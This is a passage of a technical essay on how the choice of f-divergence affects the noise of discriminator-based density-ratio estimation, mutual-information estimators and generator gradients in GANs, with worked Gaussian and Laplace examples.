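Shen and colleagues point out that, at that moment, the forward-KL loss matches a variant of noise-contrastive estimation called importance sampling, and the reverse-KL loss matches inverse importance sampling. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, and it is unreliable when a few samples get most of the weight.

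The forward-KL loss also has a close precedent in Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, which estimates the missing constant by importance sampling and then maximises the likelihood. Minimising the forward-KL loss over the constant term of $D$ leaves the objective of this method. *Noise contrastive estimation*, a different paper from the 2010 one with almost the same title, compares the method with the logistic one. The logistic method always has the smaller asymptotic variance when $n$ grows with $m/n$ held constant, and the two become equivalent when $m$ grows with $n$ fixed. Theorem 11 and Proposition 12 show the same patterns for forward KL. *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance* (2018) likewise finds that the objective derived from forward KL is the best choice for a normalised model, but is no longer the best once the estimate relies on noise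 samples.

### Neural discriminators

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a neural discriminator. The theorem assumes a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but swapping two hidden units in a network changes its parameters without changing its output, so the minimum is not unique. The theorem also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows, but image discriminators often have more parameters than there are training images.

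More fundamentally, the loss may have no minimum. Finite sets of real and generated images normally have no image in common, so a flexible enough network can separate them perfectly. It can then keep lowering the logistic loss by pushing $D$ towards $+\infty$ on the real images and $-\infty$ on the generated ones. The same happens with the other losses, and the two KL losses have no lower bound. The estimate of $\ln r$ then depends on whatever stops this process, such as early stopping or a constraint on the network, and formulas based on the exact minimum don't describe its noise.

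In practice nobody trains the discriminator to that point. In the CelebA experiment, Shen and colleagues gave the discriminator one minibatch step per generator update. They also used spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the network's output can change as its input changes. This limit probably helps stability, but it may also prevent the network from representing the true $\ln r$.

Once the class excludes $\ln r$, the losses no longer have a common target, and comparing their variances isn't enough. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) describes the targets in terms of Bregman divergences, which measure the error of a fitted ratio using a convex function $\phi$. The second derivative $\phi''(r)$ is the weight on errors at ratio $r$. It is $1/r$ for the forward-KL loss, and for the logistic loss it is $1/(r+r^2/\lambda)$, which falls off faster. The paper instead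 designs losses whose weight increases with $r$. These should fit large ratios more closely, but by the variance formula above they put more weight where generated samples are scarce. In work on diffusion models, *One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (2025) also fits ratios with a choice of $\phi$, and *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) extends its classifier-based loss in the same way.

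Even the value of $\lambda$ is unclear in ordinary training. Each minibatch holds equal numbers of real and generated samples, which suggests $\lambda=1$, where the JS loss is already the logistic loss. But over many steps, the real images repeat while the generated ones are always new. If the generator changed slowly enough for the discriminator to average over those steps, the effective $\lambda$ would be large, and the JS loss would be less efficient than it could be, by a factor of almost three in the two-Gaussian example. I know of no measurement that shows which description fits a real GAN better.

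The weights matter even for a discriminator that takes a single step, because the noise in one minibatch gradient depends on $V$, which contains the squared weights, and not on $H$. If an overconfident discriminator outputs $D=10$ on one generated image, the forward-KL loss gives that image a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, against 1 for each real image, so the generated image determines almost the whole update. The logistic loss at $\lambda=1$ gives it a weight just under 1. This difference in weights may explain the CelebA result better than asymptotic efficiency does, since it requires neither a fitted optimum nor a discriminator that can represent $\ln r$.

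## Why divergence estimates get noisier as the distributions separate

A discriminator that outputs exactly $\ln r$ still gives a noisy estimate of forward KL. With $D=\ln r$, the forward-KL bound becomes

$$1+\mathbb E_{p^*}[\ln r(x)]-\mathbb E_{p_\theta}[r(x)].$$

If the generator covers the data, the last average is 1, because $\int p_\theta\,(p^*/p_\theta)\,dx=\int p^*dx$. Training estimates it with $\bar r$, the average ratio over $m$ generated samples. When the distributions are far apart, nearly all generated samples have a ratio close to zero, and the exact average is 1 only because rare samples have very large ratios.

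### The exponential lower bound

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance of $\bar r$ grows at least exponentially with the divergence. The proof is short. The variance of $\bar r$ is the variance of a single ratio divided by $m$. A single ratio has mean 1, and its mean square is

$$\mathbb E_{p_\theta}[r^2]=\int \frac{p^*(x)^2}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx=\mathbb E_{p^*}[r].$$

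By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $\mathbb E_{p^*}[r]=\mathbb E_{p^*}[e^{\ln r}]\ge e^{\mathbb E_{p^*}[\ln r]}$. The exponent is the forward KL. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{\mathbb E_{p^*}[r]-1}{m}\;\ge\;\frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1}{m}.$$

The real samples add independent noise, so the divergence estimate is at least this noisy. To bring the standard deviation of $\bar r$ down to 0.1, a batch needs at least 172 generated samples if the KL is 1, about 15,000 if it is 5 and 2.2 million if it is 10. Song and Ermon conclude that the batch must grow in proportion to $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, though the inequality shows only that it must grow at least that fast.

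It sometimes has to grow much faster. In the two-Gaussian simulation by Shen and colleagues, the forward KL at $\mu=0$ is only 0.31, yet $\mathbb E_{p^*}[r]$ is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, points out that the gap between $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\mathbb E_{p^*}[r]$ can be arbitrarily large. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, which dampens rare large values, while the variance depends on the square of the ratio.

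### Two Gaussians $\delta$ apart

Let the generator produce a standard normal and let the data be normal with mean $\delta$ and variance 1. Then $\ln r(x)=\delta x-\delta^2/2$. Averaging this over the data gives a forward KL of $\delta^2/2$. The mean square of the ratio under the generator is $\mathbb E[e^{2\delta x-\delta^2}]=e^{\delta^2}$, so the exact variance of $\bar r$ is $(e^{\delta^2}-1)/m$. With $m=1{,}000$:

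| Separation $\delta$ | Forward KL | Lower bound on variance | Exact variance | Standard deviation | Expected samples beyond $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 | 0.04 | 159 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.089 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.0 | 8,886 | 94 | 0.03 |

At $\delta=4$, the quantity with a standard deviation of 94 has a true value of 1.

The last column explains why. Generated samples beyond any point $t$ supply a share of the expected average equal to the probability that a real sample falls beyond $t$. Half of the real samples lie beyond $\delta$, so generated samples beyond $\delta$ must supply half of the expected average. At $\delta=4$, a run of 1,000 generated samples has a 97% chance of containing none beyond 4. The average ratio has a mean of 0.5 across those runs and is well below that in many of them, since the largest of 1,000 samples is typically near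 3.2 and samples below 3.2 supply only 21% of the expected average. In the other 3% of runs, a single sample beyond 4 raises the average to nearly 3 or more, and the mean over these runs is about 17. About one run in 3,500 has a sample beyond 5, which raises the average above 160.

Because the bound subtracts $\bar r$, a typical run slightly overestimates the divergence. This part of the error can't exceed 1, since $\bar r$ is never negative. A rare run underestimates the divergence by far more. With a sample at 5, the estimated KL is about −154 instead of 8. Someone who repeated the estimate ten times would probably get similar values and conclude that it was precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a variance computed from the samples is an unreliable guide to whether the average has converged.

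Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the true variance can overstate how many samples are needed. About $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient for $\bar r$ to be close to 1 in most runs, provided that $\ln r$ doesn't vary much among real samples. In the Gaussian example at $\delta=4$, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 3,000, while getting the variance down to 1 takes $e^{2\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, or 8.9 million. The variance criterion requires more samples because it includes runs so rare that almost nobody will ever see them. The figure of 3,000 is only a rough guide, however, because the standard deviation of $\ln r$ is 4 here, and the result fixes the required size only up to a factor on the order of $e^{4}$, or 55, in either direction. By either criterion, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

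In high dimensions, small errors can add up to a separation of 4. If a generator has a hundred independent features and gets each one wrong by 0.4 standard deviations, $\ln r$ has the same distribution as in the one-dimensional example with $\delta=4$.

### Mutual-information estimators

Most measurements of this effect come from work on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the KL divergence from the joint distribution of the two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent. Shuffling the pairs gives samples from the independent distribution, so estimating mutual information has the same form as estimating forward KL in a GAN, with the joint samples as data and the shuffled ones as generator output.

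One common estimator, NWJ, is the forward-KL bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, with the network's output shifted by a constant. *MINE* (2018) uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, $\mathbb E_{p^*}[D]-\ln\mathbb E_{p_\theta}[e^D]$. Both contain an average of $e^D$, so the exponential variance affects both.

Song and Ermon tested NWJ on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors. As they raised the true mutual information from 2 to 10 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) during training, the variance of the estimate rose from 0.06 to 99. When they cubed one of the two vectors, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the variance reached only 3.2, but the estimate was off by 4.7 nats out of 10. A network that underestimates large ratios avoids the noise but gives an inaccurate estimate.

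A third estimator, contrastive predictive coding, has almost no variance because its output can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With batches of 64, the limit is 4.2 nats, and the estimator's error was 5.9 when the true value was 10.

*A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to any discriminator $D$. If $e^D$ averages 1 over the generator's distribution, reweighting that distribution by $e^D$ gives the data distribution that the discriminator implies. The variance is then exponential in the KL divergence from this implied distribution to the generator's. An overconfident discriminator therefore makes the estimate noisy even when the generator's distribution nearly matches the real data.

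### What no estimator can guarantee

A better estimator can't fully solve the problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on forward KL from $N$ generated samples. If the bound must hold with high probability whatever the distributions are, it can almost never exceed $\ln N$, even when the data distribution is fully known.

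To see why, suppose we alter a generator so that with probability $1/N$ it outputs a sample from the data distribution. The altered generator's density is at least $p^*/N$ everywhere, so its forward KL is at most $\ln N$. But there is at least a 1 in 4 chance that none of its $N$ samples comes from the data distribution, and in that case they look exactly like samples from the original generator. A method that rarely overstates the altered generator's divergence must therefore rarely report more than $\ln N$ for the original one. With 1,000 samples the limit is 6.9 nats, so no method can certify the KL of 8 in the example above. Certifying 100 nats would take about $10^{43}$ samples.

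McAllester and Stratos prove a similar ceiling of $2\ln N+5$ for mutual information estimated from samples alone. These results contradict the MINE paper's theorem that a polynomial number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos trace the mistake to a misused inequality in the theorem's proof.

The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator without such a guarantee can still be accurate, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies and subtracts them. Assumptions about the distributions also help. If we know that both are Gaussian with variance 1, we can estimate $\delta$ from the sample means and compute $\delta^2/2$ with little error.

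### Errors in the ratio itself

A GAN also needs the ratio at individual points, and that gets harder too. In *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024), the error of a fitted ratio is its distance from $r$ in the $L_p$ norm under the generator's distribution. For $p=2$ this is the root mean square error. The lower bound, for $N$ samples in $d\ge3$ dimensions, has the form

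$$N^{-1/d}\Big\{\tfrac1L\,e^{\frac{p-1}{p}\mathrm{KL}-1}-K\,\mathrm{diam}(\Omega)\Big\},$$

where $L$ limits how fast $\ln r$ changes, $K$ limits how fast the fitted ratio changes, and $\mathrm{diam}(\Omega)$ is the width of the region containing the data. KL here is forward KL (the paper's informal statement reverses the arguments, but the derivation gives this direction). For $p=2$ the exponent is half the KL, and for $p=1$ the exponential disappears. The factor $N^{-1/d}$ means that halving the error in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times the data. The bound covers every f-divergence loss that meets some smoothness conditions.

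The theorem has a serious problem because it requires $\ln r$ to be bi-Lipschitz. In the usual sense, this means that its values at any two points differ by at least $1/L$ times the distance between them. No function from three or more dimensions to a single number can do this over a region with positive volume, because it must take equal or nearly equal values at points far apart. A version that only required $\ln r$ to be steep in most places might hold, but the paper doesn't prove one. The subtracted term also makes the bound uninformative when the fitted ratio is steep enough.

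Kitazawa's experiments are better evidence. Networks were trained on 100 five-dimensional data sets at each of several KL values from 1 to 14. For both losses tested, the $L_2$ and $L_3$ errors rose sharply with KL, while the $L_1$ error rose only mildly. Some of this growth occurs because the ratio $r$ itself gets larger. Its root mean square is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so an error that stayed at 10% of the ratio's size would also grow exponentially. A GAN works with $\ln r$, for which relative errors matter more than absolute ones.

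### Three failures in neural training, and one that isn't

A companion paper, *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024), lists four ways f-divergence losses fail with neural networks. Losses with no lower limit, such as the forward-KL loss, can fall towards minus infinity during training. Gradients can vanish when the estimated ratio goes to zero or infinity. The KL loss needs exponentially many samples. According to the paper, minibatch gradients of these losses are also biased, meaning their average differs from the true gradient.

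Minibatch gradients of an f-GAN loss are unbiased, contrary to Kitazawa's claim. The loss is a plain average over samples, so the gradients of random minibatches average out to the full gradient. Kitazawa argues that the derivative of an expectation need not equal the expectation of the derivative, but the two are equal under mild conditions, and his own proof that his proposed loss has unbiased gradients relies on this equality. Song and Ermon describe the NWJ estimator as unbiased, as do Wunder and colleagues.

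MINE's gradient estimate is biased because its loss takes the logarithm of a batch average. The gradient therefore divides by the batch average of $e^D$, and the expected value of a quotient generally isn't the quotient of the expected values. MINE reduces the bias by replacing the denominator with a moving average over past batches. *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025) reports that some bias remains and uses large batches to make the denominator less noisy.

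Kitazawa found that a supposedly biased loss diverged after 400 training steps while his own stayed stable. But the network also output the ratio in one case and its logarithm in the other, which could explain the result even if neither loss was biased.

His proposed loss belongs to a family with a parameter $\alpha$. For $0<\alpha<1$ the loss is bounded below, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it is the squared Hellinger loss up to a constant factor. He hoped that it would avoid the exponential sample requirement because the corresponding divergence has a maximum value, but a divergence can be easy to estimate even when the ratio behind it is not. He tested the loss with $\alpha=0.5$ and 10,000 samples per data set, at KL values from 1.8 to 31.8. The error in the ratio grew about as fast as with the KL loss, and the two losses gave nearly identical KL estimates.

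### Why Jensen–Shannon escapes, and what it pays

With a perfect discriminator, the JS estimate averages $\ln(1+r)$ over generated samples and $\ln(1+1/r)$ over real ones, where $r$ is the ratio of real to generated density. A generated sample with a ratio of a million contributes about 14 to the first sum, compared with a million for forward KL. The variance of each term is at most 0.65, because $\ln^2(1+u)$ is never more than $0.65u$ and $r$ averages 1 over generated samples, as $1/r$ does over real ones. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, the standard deviation of the estimate of twice JS therefore stays below 0.04, however far apart the distributions are.

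JS, however, hardly changes with distance once the distributions barely overlap. Moving the Gaussians from $\delta=4$ to $\delta=6$ raises forward KL from 8 to 18 but JS only from 0.63 to 0.69, close to JS's maximum of 0.693.

The discriminator's loss also gets flatter around its optimum as the two distributions separate, which *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates with the logistic loss of a one-parameter ratio model. In the Gaussian example, the curvature of the logistic loss in the constant term of $D$ falls from 0.5 at $\delta=0$ to 0.034 at $\delta=4$. Nearly every sample is then easy to classify, and only the few in the overlap show whether $D$ is slightly too high or too low.

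### Clipping the ratio

A direct remedy is to cap the ratio. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, keeps the MINE formula but limits $e^D$ to the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^{\tau}$ inside the average. A variable confined to a range of width $w$ has variance at most $w^2/4$, so the average has variance at most $(e^\tau-e^{-\tau})^2/(4m)$. (The printed theorem leaves out the square.)

Clipping also biases the estimate. In the Gaussian example with $\delta=4$ and $m=1{,}000$, clipping at $\tau=5$ cuts the standard deviation of the average from 94 to 0.15, but it also lowers the mean of the average from 1 to 0.32, because most of that mean came from ratios above $e^5\approx148$. SMILE subtracts the logarithm of this average, so it would overestimate the KL of 8 by about 1.1 nats and no longer gives a lower bound.

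In the Gaussian benchmark at 10 nats, SMILE with $\tau=1$ had a variance of 0.34, compared with 99 for NWJ. Clipping accounts for only a small part of that improvement, because SMILE also fits the ratio by logistic loss, and its variance was only 1.54 without clipping. The benchmark therefore supports logistic fitting at least as much as clipping. Wunder and colleagues add that SMILE is still unstable in general because it clips only one of the two terms.

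### Bridging the gap

Another approach splits one hard comparison into several easy ones. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls the underlying problem the "density chasm", which arises when telling two distributions apart is too easy. The method builds intermediate distributions $p_0,p_1,\dots,p_K$ from one end to the other, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the ratios:

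$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_K(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{K-1}(x)}{p_K(x)}.$$

Splitting the gap of $\delta=4$ into four steps of 1 replaces one variance of 8,886 with four variances of 0.0017. This requires samples from the intermediate distributions but not formulas for their densities, and each sample can be a weighted combination of a real and a generated sample.

Estimating the ratio through a chain of intermediate distributions requires a separate estimate for every step, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out, and errors in the logarithms add up along the chain. Creating the intermediate distributions by simply mixing the original two can also fail when those two barely overlap. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) adds random noise along the path so that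 the intermediate distributions cover more of the space between the original two.

With infinitely many steps the sum of log ratios becomes an integral. If $p_t$ moves smoothly from $p_0$ to $p_1$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\int_0^1\partial_t\ln p_t(x)\,dt,$$

and one network can learn the integrand for all $t$. In theory any path gives the same answer, but in practice the path matters a great deal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, propose choosing the path that minimises the variance of $\partial_t\ln p_t(x)$, averaged over $t$. They derive a formula for this variance, describe the path by a flexible curve with a few parameters, and fit the curve along with the network.

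Chen and colleagues reason that the ideal loss equals the loss that training can compute plus this path variance, which earlier methods treated as a constant. But a perfectly trained network would have an ideal loss of zero on any path, so this doesn't prove that a lower variance gives a better estimate. They call the method a heuristic.

The method worked well for estimating mutual information between Gaussian vectors. At a true value of 40 nats, the learned path gave an average estimate of 40.6 with a mean squared error of 1.0, while the errors for fixed paths ranged from 4.2 to 73. At 10 to 30 nats, a simple linear path did almost as well as the learned one. Averaging the ratio directly at 40 nats would need on the order of $e^{40}$, or $10^{17}$, samples. The result is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's limit because the method gives no guarantee, and smooth Gaussian data contain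 no hidden rare component like the one in their proof.

The learned path has to be trained, and each evaluation of the ratio takes many calls to the network to compute the integral. A GAN would also have to keep refitting the path as its generator changed.

Stein and de Frutos (2026), in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics*, avoid density ratios by counting how many samples from one distribution fall below each sample from the other and measuring how uneven the counts are. In several dimensions they average over one-dimensional projections, which can only underestimate the full divergence. Their KL estimates were steadier than a neural estimator's in up to ten dimensions, but that test relied on the coordinates being independent, which let them estimate the divergence for each coordinate and add up the results.

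### What a GAN needs from the discriminator

One could object that noisy estimates don't matter for GANs, because the generator follows the discriminator's gradient and never uses the value of the divergence. Song and Ermon similarly argue that many applications of mutual information only maximise or minimise the estimate, so an estimate that is off by a constant factor still works.

The objection is partly right. Adding a constant to $D$ changes the estimated divergence but not the gradient $\nabla_xD$, so an error in the overall scale of the ratio doesn't change the direction in which any sample moves. Training the generator also doesn't require a certified lower bound, so McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't directly affect its updates.

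For forward KL, however, the exponential noise does reach the gradient. The generator's step weights each sample by $r$, which brings back the same average. Suppose the generator adds a shift $\theta$ to standard normal noise, with $\theta=0$ at present and the data centred at 4. The slope of $\ln r$ is 4 everywhere, so the estimated gradient is exactly $-4\bar r$. With 1,000 samples and a perfect discriminator:

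| Divergence | True gradient with respect to $\theta$ | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −4 | 377 |
| Reverse KL | −4 | 0 |
| JS (times 2) | −0.14 | less than 0.03 |

Under forward KL, most steps go in the right direction but are less than half the correct size, and occasionally one is many times too large. Reverse KL weights all samples equally, and its noise is zero here only because the slope is the same everywhere. The JS weight, $r/(1+r)$, never exceeds 1, so the gradient is small but fairly precise.

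The forward-KL discriminator loss also contains the average of $e^D$, so a forward-KL f-GAN has this noise in both the discriminator and generator updates, while AGE has it only in the generator update. The original GAN has it in neither update, whichever of the two generator losses it uses. In every GAN, though, $\ln r$ is hard to learn where one of the distributions provides almost no samples.

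The noise shrinks as the generator improves and is already minor at $\delta=1$, but a generator that is close to the data overall can still miss part of it. Suppose 10% of the data belong to a cluster that the generator produces only once in 10,000 samples, and it gets everything else right. The forward KL is only 0.6, but the ratio inside the cluster is 1,000. With a batch size of 200, 98% of batches contain no generated sample from the cluster, and the forward-KL gradient from those batches has no term that pulls existing samples further into it. In the remaining 2%, one sample from the cluster gets a weight of 1,000, about five times the combined weight of the rest of the batch.

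## How discriminator error reaches the generator

The weight of 1,000 on a single sample in the missing-cluster example comes from forward KL. Other divergences would give that sample a different weight, and the weight determines how much an error in $D$ disturbs the generator.

### The weighted gradient

AGE's gradient formula comes from differentiating the f-divergence with respect to $\theta$. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so

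$$\nabla_\theta D_f=\int f'\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p^*(x)}\right)\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\,dx .$$

This is how fast the average of the function $v(x)=f'(1/r(x))$ over generated samples changes as $\theta$ moves, with $v$ itself held fixed. That average can also be written as $\mathbb E_z[v(G_\theta(z))]$, which no longer involves the unknown density, and the chain rule turns its derivative into $\mathbb E_z[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(z)^\top\nabla_x v]$. Since $\nabla_x(1/r)=-(1/r)\nabla_x\ln r$,

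$$\nabla_x v=-\frac{f''(1/r)}{r}\,\nabla_x\ln r .$$

Averaging over $z$ and putting $D$ in place of $\ln r$ gives AGE's generator step, which moves each sample along $\nabla_xD$ with weight $s=f''(e^{-D})/e^{D}$.

When its discriminator is ideal, an f-GAN follows the gradient of the true divergence. Shannon explains that the f-GAN objective never exceeds the true divergence and equals it when $D$ is ideal for the current $\theta$, so the two must have the same gradient with respect to $\theta$ at that point.

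The objectives' weights differ widely when $r$ is far from 1. The last row is the non-saturating loss that most GANs use.

| Generator objective | Weight $s$ | At $r=0.01$ | At $r=1$ | At $r=100$ | Change at $r=100$ if $D$ is too high by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $r$ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | +172 |
| Reverse KL | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| JS (times 2) | $r/(1+r)$ | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.99 | +0.006 |
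| Squared Hellinger | $\sqrt r/2$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | +3.2 |
| Non-saturating | $1/(1+r)$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | −0.006 |

An error in $D$ affects this step through both the slope and the level of $D$. The weight multiplies any error in the slope $\nabla_xD$. If the slope is off by 0.1 at a point where $r=100$, the error becomes 10 under forward KL, 0.5 under squared Hellinger and about 0.1 under reverse KL or JS. At $r=0.01$, the same error shrinks to about 0.001 under forward KL and JS but stays at 0.1 under reverse KL. An error in the level changes the weight itself under every loss except reverse KL, as the last column shows.

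The ratio $r$ averages 1 over the generator's distribution, so at most 1% of generated samples can have a ratio of 100 or more. Those few samples can still dominate the step under forward KL. Squared Hellinger limits their influence more, because the mean square of the weight is $\mathbb E_{p_\theta}[r]/4$, which is at most 1/4 however far apart the distributions are.

Points with $r=0.01$ can be common, especially early in training. Few real samples lie near them, so the discriminator has little data for estimating the slope there. Reverse KL and the non-saturating loss still give these points nearly full weight. A constant weight therefore removes one source of noise, but errors in the estimated slope still reach the generator.

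Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025), in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, derived the same weights for a generator trained to imitate a slow diffusion model in a single step. In their method, the direction $\nabla_x\ln r$ comes from two other networks, one for the diffusion model and one for the generator, and the discriminator supplies only the weight. They rate the gradient variance as high for forward KL and low for JS and squared Hellinger. They also found that the two networks' outputs differ most where the diffusion model's density is low and estimates are least reliable, and that weights increasing with $r$ reduce the influence of those regions.

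In the image experiments, divergences that cover more of the data did better on CIFAR-10, while low-variance divergences did better on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and on text-to-image generation. Gradient noise therefore seems to matter more on harder data sets, though these comparisons measured image quality, not the spread between runs.

In principle, any positive weight moves samples in the right direction. *MonoFlow* (2023) treats generated samples as particles that each move along $\nabla_x\ln r$ at a speed set by the weight, and shows that the KL divergence falls steadily. When $r$ is known exactly, the weight changes the route and the speed. But a real generator can't move its samples independently, because they all share $\theta$. The weights then determine how much each sample influences the shared update, which is why a misspecified generator reaches a different solution under each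 divergence.

Shannon suggests using this freedom to make training more stable. The reverse-KL generator step has a constant weight and should tolerate small errors in $D$, but the reverse-KL discriminator loss contains $e^{-D}$ on real samples and can produce very large updates. Shannon therefore proposes keeping the generator step and training the discriminator with the JS loss. At $\lambda=1$ this combination is exactly AGE for reverse KL, although Shannon arrived at it by considering update size rather than statistical efficiency.

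### From a wrong gradient to a wrong generator

A discriminator's output $D$ can be accurate and still give the generator a bad gradient. An error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Shen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the discriminator's second derivatives are bounded. Even with this assumption, in one dimension, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with a second derivative of at most $B$ can have a slope of up to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon B}$, so making $D$ a hundred times more accurate reduces this bound only tenfold.

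If the estimated gradient is never off by more than $\delta$, gradient descent with a small learning rate and enough steps provably reaches a point where the true gradient is of order $\delta$. The proof that this point also gives a good generator assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is small only where the divergence is close to its minimum. The final divergence then exceeds the minimum by at most a multiple of $\delta^2$. The condition rules out poor local optima, but a deep generator may have them, so the guarantee may fail in that case.

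The asymptotic variance gives a more precise account near the best generator $\theta^*$. Take a generator with one parameter and a discriminator with one parameter $\psi$. Training stops where the estimated gradient is zero, and close to $\theta^*$ that gradient is approximately

$$K(\theta-\theta^*)+C(\hat\psi-\psi^*)+\bar h .$$

Here $K$ is the curvature of the divergence at its minimum, $C$ is how much the generator's gradient shifts per unit of error in $\psi$, and $\bar h$ is the average over generated samples of $h$, one sample's contribution to the gradient when $D$ is ideal. At $\theta^*$ these contributions average to zero over the whole distribution, but a finite set of them doesn't. Setting the expression to zero and solving for $\theta$ gives an error of $-[C(\hat\psi-\psi^*)+\bar h]/K$. With $m=\lambda n$ generated samples, $n$ times its variance approaches

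$$\frac1{K^2}\Big[\,C^2\,\Sigma_D+\frac1\lambda\big(\mathbb E[h^2]+2\kappa\big)\Big],$$

where $\Sigma_D$ is the discriminator's asymptotic variance. Shen and colleagues prove the matrix version for both AGE and f-GAN.

The first term is the discriminator's noise passed through to the generator. The second term has two sources. The generator averages its gradient over finitely many samples, which produces sampling noise, $\mathbb E[h^2]$. The same generated samples were also used to fit the discriminator, so the discriminator's error is correlated with this sampling noise, which produces the covariance $\kappa$.

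AGE and f-GAN for the same divergence share $K$, $C$ and $\mathbb E[h^2]$ but differ in $\Sigma_D$ and $\kappa$. AGE is better on $\Sigma_D$ by Theorem 11, but a general comparison of $\kappa$ remains open. For reverse KL, JS and squared Hellinger, this open question matters little at high $\lambda$, because the difference in $\Sigma_D$ stays fixed while the covariance term shrinks like $1/\lambda$. Under forward KL, both differences shrink like $1/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ doesn't settle which method is better.

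If training uses one set of generated samples to fit the discriminator and an independent set to update the generator, $\kappa$ is zero and AGE has the lower variance whenever the theorem's conditions hold. The term $\mathbb E[h^2]/\lambda$ remains. Standard GAN training already draws new random inputs for the generator's step. The theory assumes one fixed set for the whole of training, so it probably overstates this part of the noise for a GAN that draws new inputs at every step.

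### Laplace data and a Gaussian generator

Shen and colleagues tested these predictions on two problems small enough to have known answers. In the first, the data come from a Laplace distribution, $p^*(x)=e^{-|x|/b}/(2b)$ with $b=1.5$, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The generator is $G_\theta(z)=\theta z$ with standard normal $z$, so it produces only Gaussians centred at zero and cannot match the data distribution. The discriminator, $\psi_0+\psi_1|x|+\psi_2x^2$, can represent $\ln r$ exactly.

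The best $\theta$ can be worked out by hand. Forward KL matches the data's variance, $2b^2=4.5$, so its ideal scale is $\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.12$. For reverse KL it is $b\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.88$, and JS falls in between. Over 500 repetitions, the variance of the fitted scale was:

| Divergence | AGE, $n=100$, $\lambda=1$ | f-GAN, $n=100$, $\lambda=1$ | AGE, $n=\lambda=1{,}000$ | f-GAN, $n=\lambda=1{,}000$ |
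|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.088 | 381 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 |
| Reverse KL | 0.060 | 3.72 | 0.0041 | 0.0054 |
| JS | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 |

Under forward KL with 100 real samples, the standard deviation of AGE's estimates is 0.30 around a target of 2.12, while that of f-GAN's is 19.5. The f-GAN estimates are also badly biased, averaging about 20. Under JS the two methods coincide at $\lambda=1$, and at higher $\lambda$ AGE's variance is 12% to 18% lower.

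The forward-KL comparison has the same flaw as the two-Gaussian simulation, in a worse form. The asymptotic variance needs a finite $\int p^{*2}/p_\theta\,dx$, but here

$$\frac{p^*(x)^2}{p_\theta(x)}\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{x^2}{2\theta^2}-\frac{2|x|}{b}\Big),$$

and the quadratic term wins for large $|x|$ whatever the value of $\theta$. At the ideal scale the expression falls until $|x|=6$ and then grows without limit, so the integral is infinite. AGE doesn't escape, because its generator step also weights samples by $r$, which makes $\mathbb E[h^2]$ infinite. The formula therefore covers neither method in this case.

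The infinity hardly affects AGE at these sample sizes. A generated sample's ratio reaches 400 only about five standard deviations out, which happens less than once in a million draws. But the infinity does undermine one of the paper's arguments. Shen and colleagues computed the covariance terms under forward KL by numerical integration in this example and found AGE's smaller at every $\lambda$ from 1 to 10,000. The exact covariance for f-GAN is infinite here, so any finite value must depend on where the integration stopped.

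### Gaussian data with the wrong mean

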